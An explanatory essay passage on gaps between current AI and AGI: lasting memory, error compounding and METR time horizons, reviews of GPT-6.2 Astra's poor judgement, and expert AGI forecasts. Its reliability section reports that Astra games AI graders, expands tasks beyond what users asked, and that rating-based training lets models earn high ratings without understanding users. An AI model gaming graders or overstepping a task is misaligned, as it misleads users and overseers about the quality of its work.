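Lasting memory has changed less. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that letting a model's weights change as it works may be the solution. The best-known results of late 2026 still depend on memory outside the weights, as GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 did. In November Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, introduced a test in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid robot. The model practises each task five times, then is tested on ten new scenes with only the notes and code it wrote during practice. This is a sensible test of learning on the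 job, although a person would pass it partly by getting better at the task, not just by using notes and code.

Notes may turn out to be enough for many purposes. People who defend current models often say that the models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the surrounding software. Todd replies that even if they are right, building that software is a large part of the problem, and nobody has AGI until it is built. In spring 2026 he judged models worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom, and at learning from experience more than about a week old.

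### Reliability and judgement

Small error rates also matter more in long jobs. If a job has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, it will complete the whole job without an error only 54% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs to do it, that a model completes at a given success rate. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Older models had done about as well at 80%, so a year's progress had lengthened the tasks a model could finish half the time more than the tasks it could finish reliably. According to the website Globaia, the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours by April 2026, though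 METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

An assistant can also complete a task perfectly and still not do what the user wanted. Reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, focus on this problem. Mowshowitz writes that it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He says it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and tends to expand the task.

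Mowshowitz also collected other people's opinions of Astra. Users with hard mathematical or scientific problems were often delighted, and one said it had completed a project he had spent two months on with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. At Every, a company with a 30-person team that tries out new models before release, nobody who tested Astra went back to it, and the team complained that it stopped too soon when asked to build a complete piece of software. Several users ended up having another model give Astra its instructions. Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

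These are mostly social media remarks from people who chose to comment, so they are weak evidence about the average user. One benchmark result also conflicts with them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the part of GDPx that measures alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data in health-care and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz doubts that the measure captures what matters. The result at least suggests that a model can improve at following rules about permission while getting worse at guessing what somebody means.

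According to Mowshowitz, Epoch AI rates GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's best model, Fable, on its capabilities index. Yet several of the users he quotes prefer Claude models for their judgement, and he writes that people had thought such failures of judgement were behind them. Judgement therefore seems to depend on how a company trains a particular model, and it can get worse from one release to the next while the index goes up. Encouragingly, a company can presumably recover judgement that its models have lost, but nobody can predict the judgement of future models from the index's trend.

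Judgement might lag because reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether an assistant understood what its user meant. Developers have to use another model or a human to rate the response instead, and the model being trained can learn to get high ratings without understanding the user. Common sense, the obstacle Mitchell identified earlier, may remain a problem in this form even in systems that can solve research-level mathematics.

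### Where forecasters part

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about whether present methods will fill these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the institute's definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that could not learn on the job would probably fail in many of them.

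Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the ten abilities by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These dates depend on his judgement that the only thing missing is one breakthrough in lasting memory, comparable in size to ones the field has made before.

As Todd describes it, the model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts with a system that can do all of a company's coding, moves to one that can do all of its AI research, and only later reaches one that matches the top experts at virtually everything. On this path, nobody needs to know today how to add a missing ability such as lasting memory, because automated researchers would work on the problem. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumed that time horizons double every four to four and a half months. Mowshowitz reads METR's report on Anthropic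 as showing progress several months ahead of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and says that a naive extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away.

Even Todd, who takes this route seriously, gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029. On that estimate, people will probably still be doing much of the work by then. If they are, when the missing abilities arrive depends on when researchers discover how to produce them, and two years of steady progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to when that will happen.
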